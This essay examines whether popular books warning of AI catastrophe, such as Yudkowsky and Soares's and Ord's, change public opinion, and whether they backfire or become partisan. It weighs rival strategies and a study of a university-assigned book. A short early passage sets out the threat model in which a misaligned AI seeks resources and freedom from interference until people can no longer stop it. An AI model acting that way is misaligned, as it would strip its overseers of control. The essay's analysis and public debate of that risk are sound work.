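# Books by Respected Non-Partisan Authors and the Public Debate on AI Risk: Influence, Backfire and Politicisation

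## What is being claimed, and which books are in question

Since 2014, several books for general readers have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe. Some people who share this worry hope that a book by a trusted author with no party allegiance can make the public and politicians take the danger seriously. Others think that books change little, or that a prominent campaign will discredit the warning or turn it into a partisan dispute. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use "influence", "neutral" and "backfire" to mean different things.

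The best-known recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, everyone on Earth will die. No superintelligence exists yet, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads.

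On 24 September 2025 MIRI reported, in social media posts that Lightnews (2025) copied, that the book was eighth on the *New York Times* hardcover non-fiction list and seventh on the combined print and e-book list. Organised buying may have helped, so these rankings are weak evidence of curiosity among the general public. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), MIRI told supporters that pre-orders and first-week sales count together towards the bestseller lists, and suggested buying a few extra copies as Christmas gifts. MIRI said it wanted to get everyone talking about the situation, and did not expect agreement on every claim.

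### The danger itself

AI risk here means the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. Engineers make these systems by having a computer repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well on some target, rather than by writing instructions for how the system should behave. A system made this way can be highly capable even though its makers are unsure what it will aim at in situations unlike its training. If it surpassed people at planning, science and persuasion, and its goals did not match what people need, it would tend to seek more resources and freedom from interference, because both help with almost any goal. People might then no longer be able to stop it.

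Those who accept the argument disagree about the odds. In *The Precipice* (2020, paperback 2021), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord covers catastrophes from which humanity could never recover. He puts the chance of one from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, and from all causes together at one in six, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of such a catastrophe if someone builds a superintelligence by present methods. Ord's figure already allows for the chance that nobody builds one, or that researchers solve the problem in time, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

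Some experts rank other harms higher, such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that people should worry far more about what humans do with AI than about what AI will do on its own, according to *A new book tackles AI hype* in Science News. In a Princeton Engineering interview, *‘AI Snake Oil’*, they point to software that helps decide who gets a job, who gets bail and how many days in hospital an insurer will pay for.

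### What a book might change

Public debate means what the public, the press and politicians discuss and believe. A book might change four parts of it. Awareness is whether people have heard of the danger from AI. Salience is how much they think about it compared with other issues. Opinion is what they believe about the danger and what they want done. Official action means laws, treaties, hearings and public spending.

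These can change separately. The *New York Times* reviewer Stephen Marche compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book to a Scientology manual, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki. Anyone who first met the argument in that review learned of it along with a reason to dismiss it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended the book as a way to understand why many people consider superintelligent AI uniquely risky. A reader can follow that recommendation and pay attention to the argument without agreeing with it. A voter may come to believe that AI could cause a disaster and still choose a candidate on the price of food, in which case the voter's opinion has changed but the salience of the issue has not. Officials can also act on advice that few voters hear about. Ord has advised the US National Intelligence Council and the British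 Prime Minister's Office.

Every claim that a book had influence also needs an account of what would have happened without it. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) attacks the AI companies' race to replace human workers and proposes ways to stop it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, called the book a masterpiece. He had already written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the most advanced AI models, so the book cannot have caused the law. His praise is evidence that a legislator who was already worried liked the book.

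A book can also reach people who never read it, through an opinion leader, someone whose views others follow. Whoopi Goldberg recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book on *The View*, an American daytime talk show, and a presenter on *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, called it a must-read. Few books are recommended to both audiences, though how each audience responded is a separate question.

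### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who want a neutral author may mean someone with no party allegiance, someone with no financial or career stake in the question, or someone who has not settled on an answer. An author can be neutral in one of these senses but not the others.

A non-partisan author is one whom people do not identify with a political party. Yudkowsky and Soares fit that description, even though they argue for a definite and drastic policy. The clearest contrast is Wynton Hall, social media director of the right-wing news site Breitbart, who wrote *Code Red* (2026) to help conservatives through what he regards as a political battle over AI. Lovely is harder to place. One of his publishers is Nation Books, a name associated with the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, and a reviewer in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* praised him. So did Greg Conti, a Princeton political theorist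 and editor at large of *Compact*, which mixes social conservatism with left-wing economics. An author can lean to one side without belonging to a party, though readers may not make that distinction.

Both industry figures and campaigners among these writers have a stake in the debate. Mustafa Suleyman, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), names no party and warns that governments may fail at what he calls the containment problem, keeping control over powerful technologies. He also co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Rowe (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, introduced him as chief executive of Microsoft AI. Among the campaigners, MIRI exists to work on this danger, and the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book carries an appeal for donations. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), invites the public to decide what future it wants with AI. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, and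 according to Porchlight Books' *About Max Tegmark* he worked with Elon Musk to launch the first grants programme for AI safety research. Narayanan, by contrast, sees his distance from Silicon Valley as an advantage because he can set his own research agenda rather than follow the industry's.

An open mind is the rarest of these qualities, at least among people who write whole books on the subject. Tegmark's publisher promises that his book covers the full range of viewpoints, but he heads an advocacy organisation. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby (2026) comes closer to having one in *The Infinity Machine*, a portrait of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. He drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and also on rivals and detractors. Yet he has firm opinions too, and in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk he called open-weight models, which anyone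 can download and run, "ridiculously dangerous".

All three kinds of neutrality matter mainly because they affect source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy an audience considers a source. The same background can make a writer seem more expert but less trustworthy. Suleyman's career suggests that he knows the technology, but it also gives readers reason to ask what he would gain from a particular set of rules. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) warns about his own discipline. He perhaps has the strongest claim to expertise, since he co-wrote one of the leading textbooks on AI (Five Books, *Books by Stuart Russell*). The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Nexus* (2024), was not trained in computing. His advantage is his popularity, as readers have bought forty-five million copies of his books.

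Cover endorsements are a poor guide here because several of these authors vouch for one another, so their praise is not an independent check. Harari praised Suleyman's book as fascinating and important, Suleyman praised Harari's as masterful, and Tegmark called Yudkowsky and Soares's the most important of the decade.

### Politicisation, polarisation and backfire

Politicisation is the process by which political actors come to contest an issue. Partisan polarisation is a growing gap between the opinions of different parties' supporters. Politicisation can occur alone, as when politicians fight over an AI bill while both parties' voters still think much the same. Supporters can also drift apart because they follow different news, before any politician campaigns on the issue. In ordinary usage, "polarizing" has a looser meaning. When Narayanan called AI "a very polarizing topic", he meant the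 split between people who expect a revolution and people who see hype, which need not follow party lines.

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters use to form their own view. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, gave one when she called *Code Red* a must-read. The book was also a *New York Times* bestseller, according to the bookseller's page for Hall. Hall's main complaint is that technology companies are building left-wing ideology into their algorithms, which is a separate harm from AI risk. Readers could take a partisan view of that complaint and remain undecided about extinction, or the partisan dispute could spread to that question too. Yudkowsky and Soares were praised on both *War Room* and *The View*, which is evidence against a party split, but MIRI picked those two examples for its own publicity.

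An effort backfires when it moves its audience, its reputation or events in the opposite direction to the one intended. In *audience backfire*, people who encounter the warning end up less worried than they would otherwise have been. If a reader finds the book unconvincing and keeps the same opinion, the book has failed to persuade that reader but has not backfired in this sense.

In *reputational backfire*, the cause loses standing, perhaps among people who never read the book. Marche's comparison to Scientology could do this. Mallaby told Mounk that Yudkowsky's view is an extreme caricature of the risk, and that a 100% probability of doom is "ridiculously high". He left out the condition that someone first builds the system, but a listener who hears only the number may judge the whole field by it. One hostile review and one interview show how the field's reputation could fall, but they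 do not establish that it did.

*Acceleration* is the worst outcome for the people giving the warning, because their warning brings the danger closer. The argument that this has happened draws on Mallaby's history of the AI companies. In his account, worries about safety produced one competitor after another: DeepMind's scientific founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on safety, the early talks between Musk and Sam Altman about founding OpenAI were all about being safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic began as a splinter group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough. However, the account concerns a small circle of founders, and DeepMind dates from 2010, before any of the books discussed here. It also doesn't settle what would have happened without these worries, since other people might have built similar companies for profit alone.

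### The books

Eleven books cover most of the combinations. In the party column, "none named" means that the publisher or bookseller does not connect the author with a party. It does not indicate how the author votes.

| Book | Author and standing | Stake in the question | Party association | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Nick Bostrom, then a philosophy professor at Oxford | Directed the Future of Humanity Institute | None named | Humanity must work out how to control a superintelligence before one arrives |
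| *Life 3.0* (2017) | Tegmark, physicist at MIT | President of the Future of Life Institute | None named | Everyone should join in deciding what future to build with AI |
| *Human Compatible* (2019) | Russell, computer scientist at Berkeley | Decades of work in AI research | None named | Engineers should rebuild AI so that machines pursue human objectives |
| *The Precipice* (2020) | Ord, philosopher at Oxford | Research and advice on existential risk | None named | Ending the risks to humanity's survival, AI among them, is a pressing moral task |
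| *The Coming Wave* (2023) | Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind | Senior post at Microsoft | None named | Societies must contain powerful technologies while they still can |
| *Nexus* (2024) | Harari, historian in Jerusalem | Co-founded an education and media company | None named | AI is a new kind of information network that threatens human existence |
| *AI Snake Oil* (2024) | Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton | Academic careers; Kapoor formerly worked at Facebook | None named | Much AI on sale does not work, and misuse by people is the larger worry |
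| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Yudkowsky and Soares, AI alignment researchers | Lead a non-profit that campaigns on the danger | None named | Superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone |
| *The Infinity Machine* (2026) | Mallaby, journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations | Long personal access to Hassabis | None named | Inventors believe they control AI, and often it controls them |
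| *Code Red* (2026) | Hall, Breitbart's social media director | Career in conservative media | Openly conservative | The Left is turning AI into a weapon and conservatives must respond |
| *Obsolete* (2026) | Lovely, journalist | Writes a newsletter of the same name | Left-leaning publisher, no party named | AI companies are racing to replace people, and the public can stop them |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set the pattern for the later warnings, and a writer in *The Times* looked back on it as "an improbable bestseller". The authors who followed him differ in so many ways that comparing their sales or reviews cannot isolate the effect of being non-partisan. Russell and Hall, for instance, differ in party association, expertise, readership and the danger they describe. To separate these influences, researchers have to give people the same warning under different authors' names.

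## Three views of what such books do

Most people who argue about these books agree that AI could be dangerous, but they disagree about the effect of public warnings. Soares believes that a book can lead people to voice worries they had kept private. Researchers at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, believe that warnings of extinction leave most people unmoved. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, believes that a popular campaign would probably damage its own cause. Some writers who find the warnings exaggerated also say that alarm does harm, because they fear it will lead to excessive regulation.

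### A book can make it safe to speak

Soares, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, announced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in May 2025 to readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years. Lots of people are alarmed about AI, he wrote, and many of them worry about sounding alarmist. He and Yudkowsky wanted to "break that logjam". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

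1. Many people with influence already fear that AI could kill everyone.
2. They keep quiet because they expect to look foolish, and not because they have weighed the danger and dismissed it.
3. A book that respected people recommend makes it less costly to speak.
4. Each public figure who speaks makes it easier for the next, until the subject becomes an ordinary one.

Soares bases the claim about private fear on what he has heard from politicians. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI systems could improve themselves, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and that this could start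 in as little as three years. Members of Congress also praised the book in private, though none would yet endorse it in public. Soares admits he can't share the details of most such conversations, and some people have told him that the officials were probably saying what their supporters wanted to hear.

His colleague Rob Bensinger made the claim about silence most directly, in a MIRI newsletter that Soares quotes. Bensinger wrote that the immediate reasons the race to build superintelligence continues are that too few people know of the danger and that some who do are afraid of looking silly. He thought people would stop discussing it in hushed tones if public figures simply started talking about it.

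One book could then have a large effect. Suppose five senators are privately worried. One would speak after reading a book that a retired general had endorsed, another once one colleague had spoken, a third once two had, and so on. The book directly moves only one senator, but all five end up speaking. If the second senator instead needed two colleagues to go first, the first would speak alone and nobody would follow. Private worry is almost the same in both cases, so the effect of such a book is very hard to predict, even for someone who knows exactly how worried everybody is.

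On this account, the book doesn't need many readers, because a new book gives interviewers a reason to raise a strange subject they would otherwise never raise. Soares hoped that the book and its media tour would push the conversation into the mainstream. Many broadcasters said they did not endorse books but invited the authors onto their shows.

Soares's best evidence that people were ready to speak is the list of those who endorsed the book before publication, among them Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. Soares also reports that famous people seldom answered unsolicited emails, and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some serious people with no stake in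 MIRI would speak publicly about the subject, but they can't show what national security professionals in general think, and they show even less about elected politicians, whose silence matters most to the argument.

Lovely has a similar ambition for *Obsolete*. In *Help me launch Obsolete* he wrote that his wildest dream is for the book to do for AI what *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, did for environmentalism, or what *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on cars, did for consumer safety. He asks what jobs will remain for children born in 2012 when they graduate from college in 2034. People already talk openly about losing their jobs, so his book depends less on getting people to discuss a subject they avoid.

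### Blunt or moderate

People who want more public discussion of AI risk disagree about how frightening it should be. Some prefer to talk about lost jobs or terrorists who use chatbots, and to leave extinction for later. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against this. First, people are good at spotting insincerity. An advocate who privately considers bioterrorism a side issue will make slightly odd arguments about it, and listeners will conclude that the advocate is confused or hiding something. Second, avoiding the topic is probably unnecessary, because in his experience officials respond better to direct talk of superintelligence. Third, the problems need different remedies, since a law against faked videos would not stop a company from building a superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be enough time to lead the public step by step from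 familiar problems to the risk of extinction.

These reasons vary in strength. Different dangers plainly do need different remedies. The claim about officials is based on people who had agreed to discuss AI with Soares and may be unusually open to his view. The argument about time depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive, which he says he does not know.

Many people who work on AI safety are less certain than he is. They might put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 15 or 30 per cent, and they want gradual measures such as more openness from AI companies and more research into the goals that AI systems form. They think a cautious tone keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful hedging and might act if someone made the case without it. Both camps believe what they say, but outsiders should be a little wary because each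 also thinks its own message is the more persuasive. The division isn't total, as Collier shows in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She points out that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommend the book to general readers while being much less certain of its main claim.

The failure of SB 1047 shows how hard it is to settle this from experience. The Californian bill would, roughly, have made AI companies file annual safety reports. Soares knew some of the people who helped to draft it and advised them to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for much tougher rules, but they did not. The legislature weakened the bill further and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed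 to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who spoke of AI regulation as a brake on competition with China or a gift to the big technology companies, rather than as protection against extinction. Soares thought that was understandable, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that both readings fit the facts. The same drafter later told him that the endorsements for the book had been surprising, but that if blunt talk worked in 2025, that would not prove it would have worked in 2023.

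Soares also separates what people say from how they say it. He uses "cowardice" to mean leaving out the real worry, and he accepts that a speaker who seems arrogant or overconfident can provoke a backlash. His view is therefore compatible with an author being blunt about the danger but modest in manner.

It also leaves room for an author from outside the field. When someone whose career consists of warning about AI says that it is dangerous, listeners learn little, because that person would probably say so whatever the latest evidence was. They learn more when someone with no such commitment says it. MIRI's own campaign used this effect by collecting praise from an economist, an actor and former security officials. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that current AI development would lead to human extinction, but that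 the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration. A sceptical reader may find that easier to trust than unqualified praise. But an outsider has to learn the subject, may get details wrong, and may have less reason to keep defending the case once the reviews turn hostile.

### Books change little

Very few people buy even a successful book. Soares told his supporters that, according to his publishers, 10,000 pre-orders would give the book a good chance of reaching the bestseller list and 20,000 would be a big deal. Twenty thousand copies is fewer than one for every 10,000 American adults. He was also asking for pre-orders from LessWrong readers, who needed less persuading than almost anyone.

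Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, a review of James Barrat's 2013 book of that name, judged a major AI event much more probable than a major asteroid strike. NASA gave asteroids serious attention while almost nobody gave it to AI, and the reviewer already hoped that Barrat's book would help to change that. More than a decade later, Soares was still trying to bring the conversation into the mainstream. Someone who doubts the power of books would expect this, though nobody knows how much less attention the subject would have had without Barrat's book.

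If books don't move opinion, the main alternatives are money and events. A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, thought a moratorium unlikely because seven of the largest technology companies have invested heavily in AI and nobody will write off that much shareholder value. Companies and investors also spend money on politics directly, and even readers fully persuaded by a book can do little to counter that. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), a network of political funds called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry's agenda and oppose those who don't.

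Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case that extinction is the wrong theme for reaching the public. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and they want governments to regulate it. When few voters care about an issue, they argue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, and at present that favours the companies. So they want a mobilised public, and they doubt that talk of extinction can produce one, for three psychological reasons:

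- People avoid reminders of their own death. When they meet one, they tend to defend the beliefs they already hold and push the message away. The researchers name "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a message that may attract attention and then suffer this fate.
- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year and 512-fold in three, and intuition supplies a far smaller number. A story in which AI improves that quickly therefore feels unrealistic.
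- People engage most easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through a takeover by machines. What most people have is *The Terminator*, which makes the danger seem like a film plot.

They support this with polling and search data. In various polls, about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that share has held steady. Yet in the researchers' own survey of June 2025, covering about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Prominent open letters and an international summit had almost no effect on searches for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The researchers conclude that campaigners should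 talk about jobs and children. Extinction also came last of the six themes in their test of messages on Americans.

The search data are suggestive, but a person can hear a warning and believe it without ever looking it up. The researchers also list popular works that raised an issue's salience, such as the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) and *The Day After* (1983), a television film about nuclear war. Nuclear war is an extinction-level subject too, but they answer that audiences in 1983 knew pictures of Hiroshima and many older viewers remembered bombed cities. They argue that a work about extinction by AI has nothing in its audience's memory to draw on.

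A larger difficulty is that they and Soares are partly talking about different people. He wants senators, generals and broadcasters to say aloud what they already fear. A message might persuade them to do that even if it fails to make an ordinary American sign a petition. It is also unclear whether messages about jobs would mobilise people any better. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political accounts of what AI does to the economy and found that they shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to take part in political action.

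Clara Collier objects to the book on different grounds. She worries about superintelligence herself, but she rejects the idea that anything that makes people think about AI risk must be good. Her main example is *fast takeoff*, the idea that AI will quickly jump from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Collier thinks this makes sense only if takeoff is fast, because otherwise researchers could learn from each generation of systems before the next arrived. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff.

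Readers who expect a sudden jump have reason to support strict international limits on computer chips, while those who expect gradual change have reason to fund research on present systems. If Collier is right, the book could raise awareness and still steer people towards a policy that its case doesn't support. She does not claim to know how newcomers will react to the book, and she says she cares less about awareness than about whether the arguments are sound.

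### A prominent campaign does harm

In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht thinks that public attention to AI can itself be the problem. Once voters care about AI, politicians connect it to whatever they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking corporate power, comes to advocate pausing AI, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, an opponent of the big technology companies, comes to criticise the AI laboratories. Leicht also expects voters to blame AI for job losses and cultural changes that have other causes. The fate of an AI law then depends more on the economy and the popularity of its sponsors than on whether the law would work.

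His example is the AI bill that Sanders proposed with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democratic congresswoman. AI safety advocates had reached both politicians early and influenced what they said, and Leicht admits that this "sounds a lot like success". But he thinks the bill is badly designed and has almost no chance of passing. He also thinks that trying to make AI a more prominent political issue makes AI policy more volatile, so that very good and very bad results both become more likely.

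Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely disaster already is. Suppose a campaign is equally likely to raise or lower the risk of catastrophe by twenty percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 95 per cent should welcome the campaign, because the risk could fall by twenty points but rise by only five. If they put it at 10 per cent, they should reject the campaign, because the risk could rise by twenty points but fall by only ten. This explains much of the disagreement between MIRI and its more moderate allies, who can agree about how politics works and still want opposite campaigns. Leicht acknowledges that people who see unbearably high odds of doom will take whatever progress they can get.

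He thinks some measures, such as large-scale redistribution if AI destroys jobs, will never pass without public pressure, and he advises advocates to prepare good proposals for them before the public starts to care. Public anger also works well for stopping things, because people can block a bill without agreeing on an alternative. But he thinks international treaties and rules for the most advanced AI models need precision, and that a crude version could do more harm than none. For these, he wants both companies and safety advocates to use their political spending to keep politicians from making AI a campaign issue for a while. Politicians who have not yet taken a public position have little at stake and can still compromise.

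The obvious objection is that this excludes voters from a decision that affects them all. Leicht says the objection keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve the problem during their terms, at least until the next presidential election, and that voters can then judge the result. His approach works only if the companies compromise without public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the opposite, because they think lobbyists do best in quiet politics. Leicht accepts that if companies refuse every compromise, safety advocates have a good reason to go public.

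He had criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's project two weeks before their book came out. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he took the book's title as an early sign that a popular movement would have to oversimplify. He expects such a movement to struggle because useful policies change with the technology. One formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could use death counts to decide when to switch from seat belts to speed limits, but AI campaigners have no comparable measure of extinction risk. Without one, he thinks, anti-corporate or environmental causes with simpler demands could take over the movement.

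Leicht also fears for existing public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because they believed the opposition was spontaneous. If safety groups had visibly organised it, supporters of the ban could have called it *astroturfing*, a paid campaign that poses as a grassroots one. Careful policy organisations could also suffer if the public blamed them for protesters' behaviour.

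Radicals can also help moderates. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer about Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, but her organisation credits the protests with drawing attention to insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he doubts that it would happen with AI, where the same funders often support both.

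Several of these objections apply to a movement more than to a book. A book has no members for another cause to recruit, and it need not demand a particular law. A mistake by an author with no ties to the safety organisations would also do those organisations less damage. The remaining objection, to salience, applies to any book that succeeds.

People who fear a party split usually have climate change in mind. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, told Transformer that climate had become polarised in the United States and that his movement must avoid this "at all costs". The worry is that a universal message does little to prevent such a split. Everyone has a stake in the climate, but the remedies threatened particular industries, which had reason to present the issue as a left-wing cause. The remedies also resembled things the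 left already wanted. Regulation of AI companies could become partisan in the same way. Once supporting a measure means siding with the other party, politicians have reason to oppose it whatever its merits, and it stalls.

This implies that an author should stay off other subjects. Someone who warns of extinction and also publishes opinions on immigration or the Middle East gives half the audience a reason to treat the warning as part of a package they dislike. Even if those opinions are correct, they reduce the author's credibility with the people who still need persuading. The advice can't extend to AI policy itself, because a call for treaties and limits on chips is political however carefully the author words it.

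Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that talk of extinction crowds out reasoned debate, draws attention away from other risks and pushes politicians towards strict rules that could stop useful inventions. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They grant that AI can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them calmly. The signs of technopanic they look for include religious language about the end of the world, allusions to films such as *The Matrix*, calls for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls.

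Yudkowsky is their first example, because he wrote in a 2023 *Time* essay that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a proposal can repel people who might have listened to his account of the danger. *The end is nigh*, a hostile review in The Spectator, argued that the book's plan for military enforcement could itself start a nuclear war.

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors document the rhetoric well but show less about its effects, saying only that it "can motivate" strict rules. Their list includes the historian Harari and Peggy Noonan, a columnist for *The Wall Street Journal*, who were charged with spreading panic even though neither built a career on AI safety. An outside author could therefore face the same charge.

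### Whether polarisation is worth avoiding

Some people who worry about AI reply that a party split will come anyway. If AI becomes as important as they expect, voters will care about it, and in a two-party system the parties take opposing sides on almost anything voters care about. Restraint by a few authors would then delay the split slightly and lose years of public attention. Others say that support from half the country is better than none, since the party that supports them may win the next election and a shocking event may persuade the rest. The usual answer is that half the country is enough to sustain a movement but not to pass a treaty that must survive changes of government.

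A further reply concerns who shapes the debate when others stay silent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) points to a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down AI law in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington. At every stage, one side was organised and the public was not. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) likewise suggests that the field may get what it wants only by broadening its base.

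Broadening the base can cause the partisan split, though. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes talking to people in town halls, unions and churches, which need not favour a party. It also proposes working with movements such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. Many Republicans would take that alliance as a sign that AI safety is a cause for the other party, whatever the campaigners said about AI.

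*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports the one experiment that bears directly on this, and its results give the pessimists less support than they might expect. Political accounts of AI's economic effects reduced support for the most extreme petitions, which the researchers read as a fall in polarisation. They suggest that AI may not divide people as past economic shocks did, because its effects are so uncertain. But they tested economic arguments rather than warnings of extinction, and a single exposure in a study can't reproduce the effect of years of party leaders attacking each other.

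### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement is about values and the likelihood of catastrophe, which no study of books will settle. The rest depends on five factual questions.

- Do readers change their minds, and does the change last? If a book mostly attracts people who already agree, its sales say little about persuasion.
- Does influence spread beyond the readers? Soares needs only a few well-placed people to speak and others to follow them. If those few speak and nobody follows, the small readership becomes decisive.
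- Does the author matter? The case for a trusted outsider requires that the same warning persuades more people under one name than under another.
- Does alarm repel people? Trippenbach and colleagues expect most of the public to push away a message about death, while Soares expects people to distrust a message that avoids it.
- What turns an issue into a party quarrel? If salience alone does it, every successful book carries the risk. If it takes industry money, party leaders or an author's other opinions, a careful author could reach a large audience without setting it off.

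## Whether reading a book changes readers' minds

A survey may find a book's readers more worried than other people only because worried people chose to read it. To measure the book's effect, researchers need readers who did not choose it themselves. They also need to question those readers again long afterwards, because a change of mind that fades within a month is of little use to a campaign. The study that comes closest to meeting both conditions is about food.

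### A book the university chose

In 2007 the University of Pennsylvania mailed Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma* (2006) to its roughly 2,000 incoming first-year students and asked them to read it before they arrived. The 464-page book describes how American food reaches the table, and in it Pollan buys a newborn calf and follows it to slaughter. Like several of the AI books, it was a well-reviewed bestseller that mixed argument with stories and aimed to change general readers' minds.

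*Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* (Hormes, Rozin and colleagues, 2013) compared students who had received the book with students in the same introductory psychology course who had not. The 2007 sample had 320 first-year students, who had received the book, and 274 older students, who had not. Of the first-years, 54 per cent said they had read all or most of it, 40 per cent some or a little, and 6 per cent none. Nearly all the older students had read none.

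Everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about food, farming and corporations from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. In autumn 2008 they put the same statements to the course's next intake. This time 172 second-year students had received the book a year earlier, and about 400 others had never received it. These are the average scores that Hormes and colleagues report for the combined measure and four of the statements:

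| Statement | 2007, received the book | 2007, did not | 2008, received it a year earlier | 2008, never did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven combined | 5.41 | 4.30 | 4.62 | 4.55 |
| The quality of American food is declining | 6.74 | 4.79 | 5.57 | 5.03 |
| I oppose subsidies that promote eating corn | 5.04 | 3.77 | 4.11 | 3.54 |
| I am inclined to buy and eat organic food | 5.42 | 4.12 | 4.51 | 4.59 |
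| I am reluctant to eat meat | 2.54 | 1.67 | 1.95 | 2.11 |

In 2007, students who had received the book and those who hadn't differed by 1.1 points on the combined score, or about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). A year later the difference had almost vanished. The gaps on two beliefs outlasted the rest but also shrank, from 1.95 points to 0.54 on food quality and from 1.27 to 0.57 on corn subsidies. On organic food and meat, the students who had received the book then scored slightly below the others, though by too little to rule out chance.

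The researchers offer two explanations for the fading. People forget what they read and how it made them feel. They also have habits, and someone who intends to give up meat but fails may return to their old opinion to avoid feeling inconsistent. The two beliefs that lasted were probably new to most of the students, and holding them did not require them to change their diet.

This is mildly encouraging for people who write about AI risk. Many of their readers have no settled view of superintelligence, and believing that it could be catastrophic doesn't require them to change everyday habits such as what they eat. But a belief that lasts because it requires no change in behaviour may also not lead to any action. The researchers did not measure behaviour, so nobody knows whether the students who still opposed corn subsidies acted on that view.

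The design has weaknesses. The university chose who received the book by year of entry, not at random, so first-years and older students may have differed anyway. The university also held a lecture, group discussions and other events about the book, and the researchers could not separate the effect of these events from the effect of reading. Students can take the course only once, so the 2008 survey questioned different people. It shows how groups differed a year later, but not whether individual students changed their minds.

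The 2007 comparison also rests on fewer people than the sample size suggests. The degrees of freedom reported with the statistical tests, which depend on the number of people analysed, imply that the attitude analysis included only about 310 students, of whom at most about fifty were in the group that had not received the book. The difference between the groups is still larger than chance would easily produce, but its exact size is uncertain.

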